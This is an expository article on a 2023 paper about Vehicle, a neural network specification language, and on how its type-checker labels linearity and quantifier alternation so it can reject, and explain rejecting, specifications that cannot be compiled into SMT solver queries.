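# Compiling higher-order neural network specifications to SMT solvers: the 2023 paper by Daggitt, Atkey, Kokke, Komendantskaya and Arnaboldi

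## Why some specifications cannot be sent to a solver

Vehicle is a programming language for specifying what a neural network must do. Its compiler translates specifications into queries for an automatic solver. The language can express more than the solvers can handle, so the compiler has to reject some well-formed specifications. *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers* (Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues, 2023) describes how the compiler can detect these specifications and tell the user what causes the problem. "Higher-order" means that functions in the language can take other functions as arguments and return them as results.

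### What a verifier decides

A trained network is a function f from a list of numbers to one or more numbers. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) describes the usual form of the verification problem. The user supplies a region P of inputs and a region Q of outputs, both bounded by linear inequalities, and the verifier decides whether f maps every point of P into Q.

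Neural network verifiers such as Marabou are specialised SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. An SMT solver looks for values that make a formula true, where the formula may contain arithmetic as well as "and", "or" and "not". *A Quantifier Elimination Algorithm for Linear Real Arithmetic* (Monniaux, 2008) describes the case of linear arithmetic, where the solver returns either "not satisfiable" or a model, meaning one number for each variable. For example, given 0 ≤ 2x ∧ 3x ≤ 1, it can return x = 0. If we add the condition x > 1, no model exists.

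Solvers divide formulas into classes called logics. The relevant one here is QF_LRA, quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. "Linear" means that a formula may multiply a variable by a constant but never by another variable. "Quantifier-free" means that it contains no "for all" or "there exists". A query is a single satisfiability question of this kind. The solver searches for values of all the variables at once, so every query amounts to a single "there exists" covering all of them. According to Daggitt and colleagues, network verifiers generally support only some subset of QF_LRA, extended with the network itself.

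Most of what people want to know about a network is a "for all", though, and the way round this is to search for a counterexample. The paper's example is monotonicity: a network with five inputs should never lower its output when one particular input rises and the others stay put. Lenders face a requirement of this sort for credit scores. A helper function first expresses "the others stay put":

```
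equalExceptAt : Index 5 -> Input -> Input -> Bool
equalExceptAt i x y = forall j. i != j => x ! j == y ! j
```

Here `x ! j` is component j of the list x, counting from 0. The property itself then reads:

```
monotonic : Bool
monotonic = forall x, y.
  equalExceptAt 2 x y and x ! 2 <= y ! 2 => f x <= f y
```

The compiler negates this. If the property is false, there must be two inputs x and y that meet the conditions on the left of the arrow and violate the inequality on the right, and that is something a solver can look for:

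```
x0 == y0 ∧ x1 == y1 ∧ x2 <= y2 ∧ x3 == y3 ∧ x4 == y4 ∧
z1 == f [x0, x1, x2, x3, x4] ∧
z2 == f [y0, y1, y2, y3, y4] ∧ z1 > z2
```

The compiler eliminates `forall j` by writing out a case for each of the five positions j can take. Negating the property turns `forall x, y` into `exists x, y`, so the solver only has to search for values of x and y. If it finds a model of the query, that model is a concrete violation of monotonicity. A result of "not satisfiable" proves that the network is monotonic.

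Searching for a violation can still be slow. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, the common kind in which each neuron computes max(0, z) from a weighted sum z. A proposed violation is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Checking monotonicity is as hard as checking ordinary robustness, so existing verifiers apply.

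### One definition, two uses

The paper opens with a definition that is harmless in itself:

```
inRange : Real -> Bool
inRange y = exists x. f x == y
```

`inRange y` holds when some input x makes the network output y. A user can apply it to particular numbers:

```
zeroAndOneInRange : Bool
zeroAndOneInRange = inRange 0 and inRange 1
```

This compiles because each call contributes its own "there exists" and the two do not interact. The compiler can give the two inputs separate names and combine both conditions in the query `f a == 0 ∧ f b == 1`. The original specification is true exactly when this query has a model. The two formulas are therefore equisatisfiable, which is what a compiler of this kind has to guarantee.

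Later, perhaps in another file, the user writes one more line:

```
surjective : Bool
surjective = forall y. inRange y
```

A function is surjective when it reaches every possible output. After the compiler expands `inRange`, the property is `forall y. exists x. f x == y`, with one quantifier inside the scope of an opposite one. The input x may now depend on y, and there are infinitely many y, so giving each x its own name no longer works. Negating the property doesn't help, because it gives "there is a y such that for all x, f x differs from y", and a solver that picked a value for y would still have to handle the "for all" over x. The definition and declared type of `inRange` are the same in both uses. The problem comes from placing its `exists` inside a `forall`, and a user who reads only the last line cannot see that `exists`.

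### Does an equivalent query really not exist?

Daggitt and colleagues conclude that no quantifier-free set of queries is equisatisfiable with `surjective`. They intend f to be very general, so it could be existing C++ code, a neural network, or an unknown function for the solver to find. If the solver has to find f, their claim is false when taken literally, because the function f x = x satisfies `surjective`, and so the trivial query `0 == 0` is equisatisfiable with it. The claim needs to mean that no fixed set of queries gives the right answer for every f.

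In that form it is true. The paper offers no proof beyond pointing to the alternation, but there is a short one. Take any finite list of quantifier-free queries that refer to f by name. If a query has a model, that model depends on the value of f at only finitely many points. Choose values of f at finitely many points so that as many queries as possible have models. The answers to all the queries are then the same however f is extended to other points. The satisfied queries stay satisfied, and if some extension satisfied another query, the finitely many values that query depends on could have been included in the original choice, which would then have satisfied more queries. But one extension of f reaches every real number and another is bounded, so the solver gives the same answers for both even though `surjective` is true only of the first.

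A compiler that treats the network as a black box cannot translate `surjective`, even if it knows that f is a ReLU network. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024) note in *Query languages for neural networks* that ReLU networks with one input can compute every continuous function made of finitely many straight pieces. Such a function can pass through any finite set of points and then either flatten out or run off to infinity in both directions, so those points do not determine whether it is surjective. If the solver also had to find f, no algorithm could settle every formula with freely nested quantifiers. *The Universal Fragment of Presburger Arithmetic with Unary Uninterpreted Predicates is Undecidable* (2017) extends its undecidability result to quantified linear arithmetic over the reals with a single unknown predicate.

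Wurm shows, however, that if a network's weights are known, a quantifier-free linear formula can describe the whole network, and the formula's size grows only in proportion to the network's. For instance, a neuron y = max(0, z) becomes (z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z ≥ 0 ∧ y = z). Linear real arithmetic also allows quantifier elimination, meaning that every formula with quantifiers has an equivalent one without. Monniaux gives the example "for all x, if x ≥ y then x ≥ 3", which is equivalent to y ≥ 3.

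The paper does not apply quantifier elimination to its own example, but doing so is straightforward. Suppose the network is the single neuron f x = max(0, x). Then `f x == y` becomes (x ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (x ≥ 0 ∧ y = x), and eliminating x leaves y ≥ 0, the range of the function. The property `surjective` becomes the claim that every y satisfies y ≥ 0. Its negation is the query y < 0, which is in QF_LRA and has the model y = −1, so the function is not surjective. In principle, the same steps produce a quantifier-free query for any known ReLU network.

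The drawback is the computation that the elimination step requires. The classical method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes a variable by pairing each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds, and the number of inequalities can grow very quickly as this repeats. *FMplex* (Promies, Nalbach and colleagues, 2023) gives the method's worst case as doubly exponential in the number of variables eliminated, and presents an alternative that is singly exponential. A network that reads images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs to eliminate. Grohe and colleagues describe the same approach, substitution followed by elimination, and call the algorithms "notoriously complex".

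Surjectivity can be checked with a simpler query when the network f has a single output and applies no ReLU to it. Let f0 be f with all its biases removed, where a bias is the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. Froese and colleagues (2024) prove, for networks with one hidden layer, that f is surjective exactly when f0 takes both a positive and a negative value. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) use the same test at any fixed depth in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. Doubling the input of f0 doubles its output, so if f0 takes values of both signs, it takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values. The biases shift the output of f by a bounded amount, so f does too, and by continuity it takes every value in between. The alternating property therefore reduces to `f0 a > 0 ∧ f0 b < 0`, a query of the same shape as the one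 for `zeroAndOneInRange`.

This does not contradict the black-box argument, since f0 is a different network, which somebody has to build from the weights of f. A compiler could not find the trick by rearranging the specification, because the trick is a theorem about surjectivity and carries over to few other properties. The 2024 paper leaves the complexity open for networks with several outputs, but conjectures that the problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes in which each further alternation of quantifiers can raise the level by one.

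Some properties with alternating quantifiers are provably complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. One example is the existence of a backdoor in an image classifier, meaning a small patch that forces a chosen label for all images it is applied to. Wurm proves that detecting such a patch is complete for that level when its pixels take values from a finite set. A polynomial number of ordinary robustness queries therefore cannot decide whether a backdoor exists unless the hierarchy collapses, which few complexity theorists expect.

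So the paper's claim is right for a compiler that passes the network to the verifier by name. Once the weights are available, the obstacles are the amount of computation required and the lack of network verifiers that accept nested quantifiers. In practice, the user can't verify the specification in either case and needs to know why.

### How earlier tools handled it

One response is to design the language so that nobody can write the offending formula. Daggitt and colleagues cite Liquid Haskell, which adds logical conditions to the types of Haskell programs, and Cryptol, a language for cryptographic algorithms. Neither lets users place `exists` freely. That rules out `surjective`, but also `inRange` and therefore `zeroAndOneInRange`, which is solvable. Non-linear arithmetic is harder to ban this way, because almost every language has multiplication, and the ban would have to reject `x *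 x` but allow `2 * x`. A fixed grammar also suits only one solver, while a tool may use several with different abilities.

Other tools accept every specification and report an error only if the solver fails. F*, a programming language with built-in proof, sends its proof obligations to the SMT solver Z3. The paper's appendix shows how version 2021.06.06 handled the claim that f x = x + 1 is surjective on the integers, which is true because x = y − 1 always works. F* reported a failed assertion, gave "incomplete quantifiers" as the reason four times, and suggested raising the resource limit or a setting called fuel. The paper objects that neither remedy would have worked and that the phrase means little to anyone who doesn't know how Z3 works internally. It also says that the message fails to identify the alternating quantifiers as the source. This is a little harsh, because the message ends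 with a second location, columns 27 to 46, which is exactly the inner `exists x . f x == y`. The message therefore points to the right place but doesn't explain what is wrong there. The paper adds that F* can handle alternating quantifiers when the user supplies hints called SMT patterns, but that no suitable pattern exists for this example.

Z3's front end for SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, takes a third approach. It first normalises the input by expanding all function definitions until a plain formula remains, then checks whether that formula belongs to the logic the user declared. This check rejects exactly the formulas outside the logic, but normalisation discards the program the user wrote. For a version of `surjective` declared as QF_LRA, Z3 reported only that it did not support the quantifiers, not where they were or how they interacted.

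The appendix shows the same weakness with multiplication. A five-line program defines f as the product of its two arguments on line 3, calls it as `f a a` on line 4, and starts the solver on line 5. Z3 4.8.12 gave the error "logic does not support nonlinear arithmetic", which is correct, but placed it at line 5, column 0, where the search starts. This hardly matters in a five-line program, but in a specification of several hundred lines, the multiplication or the `exists` may be many function calls away from the property that fails. These messages date from 2021 and are evidence only about those releases, but the information is lost because Z3 checks the formula after the calls that led to it are gone. Daggitt and colleagues therefore have the type-checker perform the check on the program as the user wrote it.

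## Tracking linearity and quantifiers through types

An ordinary type-checker works out whether each expression in a program is a number, a truth value, a function and so on. Daggitt and colleagues extend it to also work out how each expression uses quantified variables in arithmetic and how its quantifiers nest.

### The classes

Three linearity classes describe the arithmetic:

| Linearity class | Use of quantified variables | Example |
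|---|---|---|
| Constant (C) | None | 3/2 + 1 ≤ 10 |
| Linear (L) | Only sums and multiples by constants | ∃x. 0 ≤ 2x ∧ 3x ≤ 1 |
| Non-linear (N) | Products of quantified variables | ∃x. x³ + 5x² − 1 ≥ x |

Five polarity classes describe the quantifiers. The last column gives what the compiler can do with a property in each class.

| Polarity class | Quantifiers | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
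| Unquantified (U) | None | 1 + 1 ≤ 2² | Evaluate it |
| Existential (∃) | Only "there exists" | ∃x. f(x) ≥ 7 | Send it to the solver directly |
| Universal (∀) | Only "for all" | ∀x. f(x) ≥ 7 | Negate it, solve, and reverse the answer |
| Parallel (P) | Both, but neither inside the other | (∀x. f(x) ≥ 0) ∧ (∃x. f(x) ≥ 5) | Split it into separate queries |
| Alternating (A) | One kind inside the other | ∀y. ∃x. f(x) = y | Reject it |

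The parallel example needs two queries, `f a < 0` and `f b >= 5`. The property is true if the first is unsatisfiable and the second is satisfiable, and no single query can establish both.

*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives an algorithm for the splitting. The algorithm keeps each "and" and "or" that lies outside all quantifiers as a node in a tree. When it reaches an `exists`, it compiles the body into a list of queries and stores the list as a leaf. For a `forall`, it does the same with the negated body and marks the leaf as negated. The tree and the solver's answers to the queries together determine whether the original property holds.

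### Why scanning the text fails

It would be simpler to search the specification for `forall`, `exists` and `*`, but the words on the page don't determine the class. The paper gives this example:

```
forall y. not forall x. f x != y
```

"Not every x misses y" means "some x hits y", so this still expresses surjectivity and belongs to class A, even though the word `exists` does not occur. The page *Verifying a specification* in Vehicle's manual warns users about this and calls alternation "not a syntactic property but a logical one". An implication negates its left-hand side too, since `a => b` means "not a, or b". In a higher-order language, the `not` may also be in a different function that takes the quantified formula as an argument and contains no quantifier itself.

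The opposite mistake is possible too:

```
forall x. exists (i : Index 5). f x ! i <= 1
```

This property has an `exists` inside a `forall` but belongs to class ∀. The variable i ranges over only five positions, so the compiler can replace the `exists` with five conditions joined by "or", much as it writes out `forall j` in the monotonicity property. Only quantifiers over infinite domains, such as the real numbers, count towards polarity.

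Multiplication causes a different difficulty. The function `lam (x : Real). x * x >= 0` tests whether the square of x is at least 0. Its result is constant if x is a constant and non-linear if x is a quantified variable, so the function can't be classified until it is applied.

### Labels on types

The compiler therefore records the classes in the types. The user writes `Real` and `Bool`, and the compiler refines them into `Real l` and `Bool l p`, where l is a linearity class and p a polarity class. `Real L` is the type of numbers that depend linearly on quantified variables, and `Bool N ∀` is the type of truth values that involve non-linear arithmetic and no quantifier other than "for all". `Bool` needs a linearity label because a comparison such as `x * x > 2` turns numbers into a truth value, and without the label the type would no longer show the multiplication.

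The resulting type system is a variant of System F, a standard calculus in which types can have parameters. Daggitt and colleagues say that a system with dependent types, where types can also mention values, might have a simpler theory, but they chose System F as the smallest setting expressive enough.

Labelling starts at the leaves of an expression. A number written out in the specification is `Real C`, the words `True` and `False` are `Bool C U`, and a quantified real variable is `Real L`. Each operation then computes the label of its result from the labels of its arguments. Addition, comparison, "and" and implication take the larger of their arguments' two linearity labels, where C < L < N, a rule called MaxLin. Multiplication follows a separate rule, MulLin.

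| MaxLin | C | L | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | C | L | N |
| **L** | L | L | N |
| **N** | N | N | N |

| MulLin | C | L | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | C | L | N |
| **L** | L | N | N |
| **N** | N | N | N |

The tables differ only in the middle cell, because adding two linear expressions gives a linear expression but multiplying them does not. The compiler can therefore tell `2 * x` from `x * x`.

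Polarity works similarly. A comparison of two numbers has polarity U, since it contains no quantifier. "And" combines the polarities of its two sides by MaxPol:

| MaxPol | U | ∀ | ∃ | P | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | U | ∀ | ∃ | P | A |
| **∀** | ∀ | ∀ | P | P | A |
| **∃** | ∃ | P | ∃ | P | A |
| **P** | P | P | P | P | A |
| **A** | A | A | A | A | A |

The remaining rules take a single polarity. NegPol gives the effect of `not`, and ExistsPol and ForallPol give the effect of putting a quantifier over the reals in front of an expression.

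| Polarity of the body | NegPol | ExistsPol | ForallPol |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | U | ∃ | ∀ |
| ∃ | ∀ | ∃ | A |
| ∀ | ∃ | A | ∀ |
| P | P | A | A |
| A | A | A | A |

A parallel body already contains a quantifier of each kind, so putting it under either quantifier makes it alternating. The compiler handles implication without a separate table, by applying NegPol to the left side and then combining the two sides with MaxPol.

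### Quantifying over reals and over positions

`forall` has to apply ForallPol when its variable is a real number, but leave the polarity unchanged when the variable is a position in a vector. The paper handles this with a type class, a feature from the programming language Haskell that lets one operator behave differently at different types, as `==` does for numbers and text.

Internally, `forall` is a function that takes another function as its argument, so `forall x. e` becomes `forall (lam x. e)`. Its use generates a constraint called HasForall, which relates the type of that argument to the type of the result. In simplified form, the main rules are:

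```
HasForall (Real L  -> Bool l p1) (Bool l p2)   if ForallPol p1 p2
HasForall (Index n -> Bool l p)  (Bool l p)
```

The rule for `Real` gives the variable the label L, keeps the body's linearity, and computes the new polarity p2 from the old polarity p1. The rule for `Index n`, the type of positions in a vector of length n, leaves the body's linearity and polarity unchanged. When the variable is a vector, the checker applies the rule for the vector's elements. Quantifying over a vector of five reals therefore counts as infinite, while quantifying over a vector of three `Index 5` elements counts as finite, because there are only 125 such vectors. A matching constraint, HasExists, handles `exists`.

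### Checking a declaration

The checker takes the declarations one at a time, in five phases. The function `square` shows what each phase does:

```
square : Real -> Real
square y = y * y
```

The user's types have no labels, so the checker inserts a meta-variable, a placeholder for an unknown label, wherever a label is missing. The declared type becomes `Real ?0 -> Real ?1`.

**Bidirectional type-checking.** The checker goes through the body, inferring the types of some expressions and checking others against types it already knows. When it meets the multiplication, it looks up the operator's built-in type:

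```
* : ∀{l1 l2 l3}. {{MulLin l1 l2 l3}} -> Real l1 -> Real l2 -> Real l3
```

The part in single braces introduces three labels, which the checker fills with fresh meta-variables. The part in double braces requires l3 to be the label that MulLin gives for l1 and l2. The checker adds this constraint to a list, along with the requirements that both arguments have the type of y and that the product has the declared result type.

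The checker tries each constraint in turn. It can solve equality constraints by unification, which finds values for the placeholders that make two types identical. The remaining constraint, `MulLin ?0 ?0 ?1`, can't be solved while `?0` is unknown, so the checker returns it to the list. A type-class constraint can fail, for example if the user compares a real number with a position, and the user then gets an ordinary type error. `MulLin` and the other label rules can't fail, because they give a result for every combination of labels. A multiplication of two variables therefore gets the label N but does not stop the type-checker.

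To track function calls, the checker adds the constraints InputLin, OutputLin, InputPol and OutputPol to a function's signature. They pass labels through unchanged and only record, for use in a later error message, that a label went into or came out of the function. The checker adds them after solving what it can, so that they take effect at each call rather than at the definition.

**Generalising.** The checker turns the remaining meta-variables into parameters of the type and puts the unsolved constraints in front. Leaving out the constraints that track calls, the result is:

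```
square : ∀{l1 l2}. {{MulLin l1 l1 l2}} -> Real l1 -> Real l2
```

The argument's label now determines the result's label at each call. In `square 3`, the argument has type `Real C`, so l1 is C and MulLin gives C for the result. In `forall x. f [0] ! 0 > square x`, an example from the paper's appendix, the quantified variable x has type `Real L`. MulLin applied to L and L gives N, so the comparison also has label N, and the whole property has type `Bool N ∀`.

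Without generalisation, the checker would have to choose one label for `square` when the user defines it. Choosing N would make it reject harmless uses such as `square 3`, and choosing C would make it accept `square x`.

The paper's worked example is `equalExceptAt`, the helper in the monotonicity specification that compares two vectors everywhere except at one position. Its only quantifier ranges over positions, so the checker can immediately assign polarity U. The linearity depends on the two vectors, so the checker can't determine it until they are known. The final type has seven linearity parameters and five constraints, for a function with a one-line body. Daggitt et al. admit that this type "looks scary", but the user never sees it. If one vector is constant and the other linear, the constraints give the result linearity L.

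### What is new in this

The core of the bidirectional algorithm is standard, the unification algorithm comes from earlier work, and only the types of built-in operations and literals are unusual. Daggitt and colleagues claim novelty just for combining two existing features, and they qualify that claim with "what we believe to be".

One feature comes from Haskell, which passes a function's constraints on to its callers. If a function compares two values of an unknown type, Haskell can infer a type for it that requires an equality operation, which each caller must supply. But a Haskell programmer who writes the function's signature has to list the constraint there. The other feature comes from Idris, a language with dependent types, whose compiler adds implicit parameters to the programmer's signature. With both features, a user can write `Real -> Real` as the type of a function such as `square`,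 and the compiler adds the parameters and the constraints between them. This matters for Vehicle because its users want to specify networks and may know nothing about type theory.

### The polarity of surjective

The two uses of `inRange`, the function that asks whether some input produces a given output, now get different labels. The checker begins with the definition itself:

```
f x == y                     U    comparison of two reals
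exists x. f x == y           ∃    ExistsPol U
```

No polarity is left unknown, since the argument of `inRange` is a number and carries none. Every call to `inRange` therefore returns a truth value of polarity ∃. For `zeroAndOneInRange` the calculation continues:

```
inRange 0                    ∃
inRange 1                    ∃
inRange 0 and inRange 1      ∃    MaxPol ∃ ∃
```

For `surjective` it takes a different turn:

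```
inRange y                    ∃
forall y. inRange y          A    ForallPol ∃
```

The label A first appears where the outer `forall` encloses a body that already has polarity ∃. The checker computes this label using only the type of `inRange`, without rereading its definition, which could be in another file or a library.

The rules still give A if `surjective` is rewritten as `forall y. not forall x. f x != y`. The inner quantifier gives ∀, the `not` turns this into ∃, and the outer `forall` gives A. The claim that some value is not in the range, `exists y. not (inRange y)`, goes from ∃ to ∀ to A. This is correct because the claim is the negation of `surjective`.

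### The acceptance test

After processing the whole program, the checker tests each property. A property of type `Bool l p` can be compiled if l is not N and p is not A. `zeroAndOneInRange` passes, as does the monotonicity property, which has type `Bool L ∀`. Its polarity is ∀ because its comparisons have polarity U and the quantifiers over x and y are both universal. `surjective` fails because of its polarity, and the property that applies `square` to a quantified variable fails because of its linearity.

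The published rules don't specify which linearity label the output of f should get, and the checker can't infer it because f has no body. L is the natural choice when the input is constant or linear, because the compiler replaces each application of f with a new variable in the query. The labels given above for these properties are based on this choice.

The test applies only to properties, so a library can contain `square` and `inRange` however their callers use them. A property that fails the test is still a well-typed program, and other parts of Vehicle may be able to use it. The *Quantifiers* and *Arithmetic* pages of Vehicle's manual list quantification over infinite sets and multiplication of reals as only partially supported for verification, but fully supported for training a network and for export to the proof assistant Agda.

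Vehicle now keeps the labels separate from the ordinary types. Its page *Type-checking a specification* lists Linearity and Polarity as internal type systems alongside the standard one, which is the default. According to an older version of that page, *Type checking a specification*, they are used to diagnose errors in the use of quantified variables. This purpose is narrower than deciding what to compile, and it suits a test that also rejects some specifications a solver could handle.

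## Turning a rejection into an explanation

A user who sees the label A on `surjective` learns that the compiler can't send the property to a solver, but not which quantifiers are responsible. Daggitt and colleagues therefore attach a derivation to each label. The derivation is the chain of steps from a quantifier or variable in the source file to the label N or A, and the compiler prints it as the error message. The word "constructively" in the paper's subtitle, *How to Deal with Rejection Constructively*, refers to this use of derivations as evidence. In constructive logic, a proof has to produce the evidence for its claim, so anyone who proves that a certain number exists must be able to give the number.

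### What a label carries

Compilers commonly store the source location of each piece of a program, which programmers call its provenance. Daggitt and colleagues extend this to labels. A derivation consists of nested nodes, each with a source location:

| Node | What it records | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| QuantifiedVariable | The quantifier that introduced a variable | Linearity |
| Quantifier | A `forall` or `exists` over an infinite domain | Polarity |
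| Negation | An operation that turned one quantifier into the other | Polarity |
| FunctionInput | A call that took the labelled value as input | Both |
| FunctionOutput | A call that returned the labelled value | Both |

The labels C and U have no derivation, because there is nothing to explain. L, ∀ and ∃ each have one derivation. P has two, one for each kind of quantifier, and N has two, one for each side of the multiplication. A has the location of the outer quantifier and the derivation of the inner one.

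The checker builds these derivations as it solves constraints. Each constraint includes the location of the operation that generated it, so when the checker solves the NegPol constraint of a `not`, it can wrap the existing derivation in a Negation node that points to that `not`. The constraints that track calls add a FunctionInput or FunctionOutput node. Implication has its own constraint so that, in its message, the checker can distinguish a `not` from the left-hand side of an arrow.

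For `surjective`, the resulting message starts at the `exists` in the definition of `inRange`, continues to the call that returns the quantified formula, and ends at the outer `forall`. The user can therefore locate the `exists`, which doesn't appear in the last line of the program.

A message about linearity has two chains, one for each side of the multiplication. For the property that applies `square` to a quantified variable x, the message first gives the location of the `*` inside `square`. Each chain then runs from the quantifier that introduced x, through the call to `square`, to one side of the `*`. For a product of two different variables, the chains would start at different quantifiers.

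These records can't always identify every quantifier that causes a rejection. In `forall y. (exists x. f x == y) and (exists z. f z == y + 1)`, the "and" combines two ∃ labels into one, which can hold only one derivation, so the message can point to only one of the two inner quantifiers. A user who removes that one will get a second error about the other.

### A quantifier that passes through two functions

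The paper's hardest example spreads the problem over three definitions. The network f is declared on line 1, and the rest of the program is:

```
3   g : Real -> Bool
4   g y = forall x. f x ! 0 >= y
5
6   notApp : (Real -> Bool) -> Real -> Bool
7   notApp h x = not (h x)
8
9   p : Bool
10  p = forall y. notApp g y
```

`g y` means that the network's output never falls below y. `notApp` takes a function h and a number x, and negates the result of applying h to x. The property p therefore means that for every y, some input makes the output smaller than y, so the output has no lower bound. This is a "for all" with a "there exists" inside it, although the program never uses the word `exists` and `notApp` contains no quantifier.

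When the checker reaches `notApp`, it doesn't know which function h will be, so it leaves the polarity open. Without the linearity labels and the constraints that track calls, the type it infers is:

```
notApp : ∀{p1 p2}. {{NegPol p1 p2}} -> (Real -> Bool p1) -> Real -> Bool p2
```

On line 10, the program passes `g` to `notApp`. This sets p1 to ∀, and NegPol then gives ∃ for p2. The derivation grows as follows:

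| Line | Step | Node added | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | `forall x` encloses a comparison | Quantifier | ∀ |
| 10 | `g` returns the formula | FunctionOutput | ∀ |
| 10 | `notApp` receives it through `g` | FunctionInput | ∀ |
| 7 | `not` reverses the quantifier | Negation | ∃ |
| 10 | `notApp` returns the result | FunctionOutput | ∃ |
| 10 | The outer `forall y` encloses the result | None; A stores the location | A |

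The error message gives these six steps in the same order. Its second step places the output of `g` on line 10, although the program only mentions `g` there and calls it on line 7, under the name h. The constraint that tracks the output is part of the type of `g`, and the checker creates a copy of it wherever the name `g` occurs. (Some column numbers in the printed message run past the end of line 10 as the paper prints it, so the program may have changed slightly after the authors produced the message.)

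The checker doesn't shorten derivations, so for `forall y. not not exists x. f [x] == [y]`, the message includes the steps where the second `not` turns the `exists` into a `forall` and the first turns it back. Both steps are correct but irrelevant to the problem.

### What the derivation proves

Daggitt and colleagues call the derivation a "proof of non-membership" in QF_LRA, which is too strong. It proves that the typing rules lead to N or A, but does not rule out a suitable solver query. In their conclusion, they claim only that such a specification may not be compilable. The rules depend on how an expression is built, not on its value, so they can reject a property that a solver could handle. The paper's appendix lists several ways this can happen.

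The simplest is cancellation:

```
forall x. x * x - x * x >= 0
```

The two products cancel and leave 0 ≥ 0, but each has the label N, and so does their difference. Daggitt and colleagues say this isn't easy to fix within their scheme.

Vectors cause false rejections because all their elements must share one type:

```
forall x. [x * x, 0] ! 1 >= 0
```

Position 1 holds the constant 0. The vector gets the largest label among its elements, N, and reading any position returns that label. A type system that gave each position its own type could avoid this.

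The appendix also lists `False and exists x. x >= 0`, which is false regardless of its second half but gets the label ∃. This label is imprecise, but the compiler still accepts the formula because it accepts existential properties. If the formula is inside a `forall`, the label becomes A and the compiler rejects the property.

The last example concerns `if` expressions with mutually exclusive conditions:

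```
(if x > 0 then y else 1) * (if x < 0 then 1 else y)
```

Daggitt and colleagues say the rules wrongly label this product as non-linear, but as printed it is non-linear, because both factors equal y when x is positive. Swapping the branches of the second `if` gives the example they presumably intended: `(if x > 0 then y else 1) * (if x < 0 then y else 1)`. At most one factor can then be y, so the product is always y or 1, but the rules still label it N because each factor has the label L.

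Another false rejection, which is not in the paper, comes from an unused variable:

```
forall y. exists x. f x == 0
```

The rules give ∃ for the inner formula and A for the whole. But y doesn't occur in the inner formula, so the property means the same as `exists x. f x == 0`, and the single query `f a == 0` is enough to check it. A polarity label records which kinds of quantifier a formula contains, but not whether the inner part depends on the outer variable.

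### Gate or diagnosis

There are two ways to use a check that sometimes rejects too much. The compiler can run it first and refuse every property labelled N or A, or it can try to normalise the specification first and run the check only if that fails, to explain the failure.

Daggitt and colleagues call the gate the "hard-line" approach. The argument for it is that specifications like the ones above are fragile, and that users can always rewrite them, because anything the solver accepts can also be written directly in the specification language. But rewriting isn't always trivial. Suppose a library function returns `[x * x, x]` and a property uses only the second element. The gate rejects the property, and the user has to split a function that someone else may have written. In return, the user learns before compilation starts whether a property is accepted, and the compiler can translate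 every property that passes.

Diagnosis can let harmless specifications through, but its error messages are sometimes wrong. For example, if a property contains both `x * x - x * x` and a genuine product `y * z`, normalisation fails because of `y * z`. However, the label N on the whole property can describe only one multiplication, which may be `x * x`. The user would then rewrite a harmless expression and get the error again. The compiler should still always have something to report, since the rules err on the side of rejection and must give N or A whenever the real problem is non-linearity or alternation.

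Daggitt et al. say that with diagnosis "no valid specifications will be rejected", but this depends on how much the normaliser simplifies. Expanding function definitions leaves `forall y. exists x. f x == 0` unchanged, so it will still be rejected unless the normaliser also removes unused quantifiers. Likewise, `x * x - x * x` will be rejected unless the normaliser cancels equal terms.

Diagnosis also comes later, because the user has to wait for normalisation to fail. Before version 0.2.0 of Vehicle, that wait could have been indefinite. That version's changelog reports that the time to compile a robustness specification for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, fell from about 50 years per image to 1.5 seconds.

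Choosing between the two would be easier with data on how often false rejections and misleading messages occur. The 2023 paper includes no count of false rejections, no timings and no user study, so its claim that the messages help users is supported only by its examples. According to the changelog, version 0.2.0 cut the type-checking time for an aircraft collision-avoidance specification from 20 seconds to 0.5 seconds, but there is no separate timing for the explanations.

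### Recording the history of normalisation

A third design would avoid the false rejections caused by unexpanded code and still explain the real ones. As the normaliser expands function calls, it could record how each piece of the resulting formula arose. If the final formula contained a product of variables, that record could be used to trace the product back to its source. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that this would produce roughly the same information as their derivations, computed while the specification runs instead of beforehand, but they raise two objections.

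The first is that the histories would take up memory at least proportional to the number of steps in the computation, while the type-checker's memory use is, they say, proportional to the length of the program. They hypothesise, without giving measurements, that the difference would be prohibitive for very large specifications. The concern is reasonable, since a `forall` over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image is one line of source but expands to 784 conditions. However, those conditions could share most of their history, and the compiler could first normalise without histories and repeat the work with them only after a failure. Valid specifications would then compile with no overhead.

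The claim about the type-checker's own memory doesn't hold for every program either. Take a chain of functions that each call the previous one twice:

```
h0 x = x * x
h1 x = h0 x + h0 x
h2 x = h1 x + h1 x
```

As with `square`, the unsolved multiplication constraint in `h0` becomes part of the function's type. `h1` has three constraints: two copies of that one and another for its own addition. `h2` has seven, and `h10` would have 2,047, not counting the constraints that track calls. The paper describes no step that merges them. The number of computation steps also doubles at each level, so recorded histories would do no better here. The program is contrived, but it shows that the comparison needs measurements.

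The second objection is that normalisation needs the whole program, whereas the type-checker can analyse an unfinished program or a library on its own. For instance, it can find that a library function returns a formula of polarity A whatever its arguments are. This is a real advantage when deciding whether to accept a program, but it matters much less when explaining a rejection, because by then the compiler has already tried to normalise the whole program.

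Vehicle's developers moved away from recorded histories in version 0.2.0, which removed provenance from normalised expressions. The release notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of vehicle-lang*, list the change without a reason. The same release made the type-checker generic, so that it could run with different sets of typing rules, and separated the standard, linearity and polarity systems.

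### How Vehicle uses the analysis

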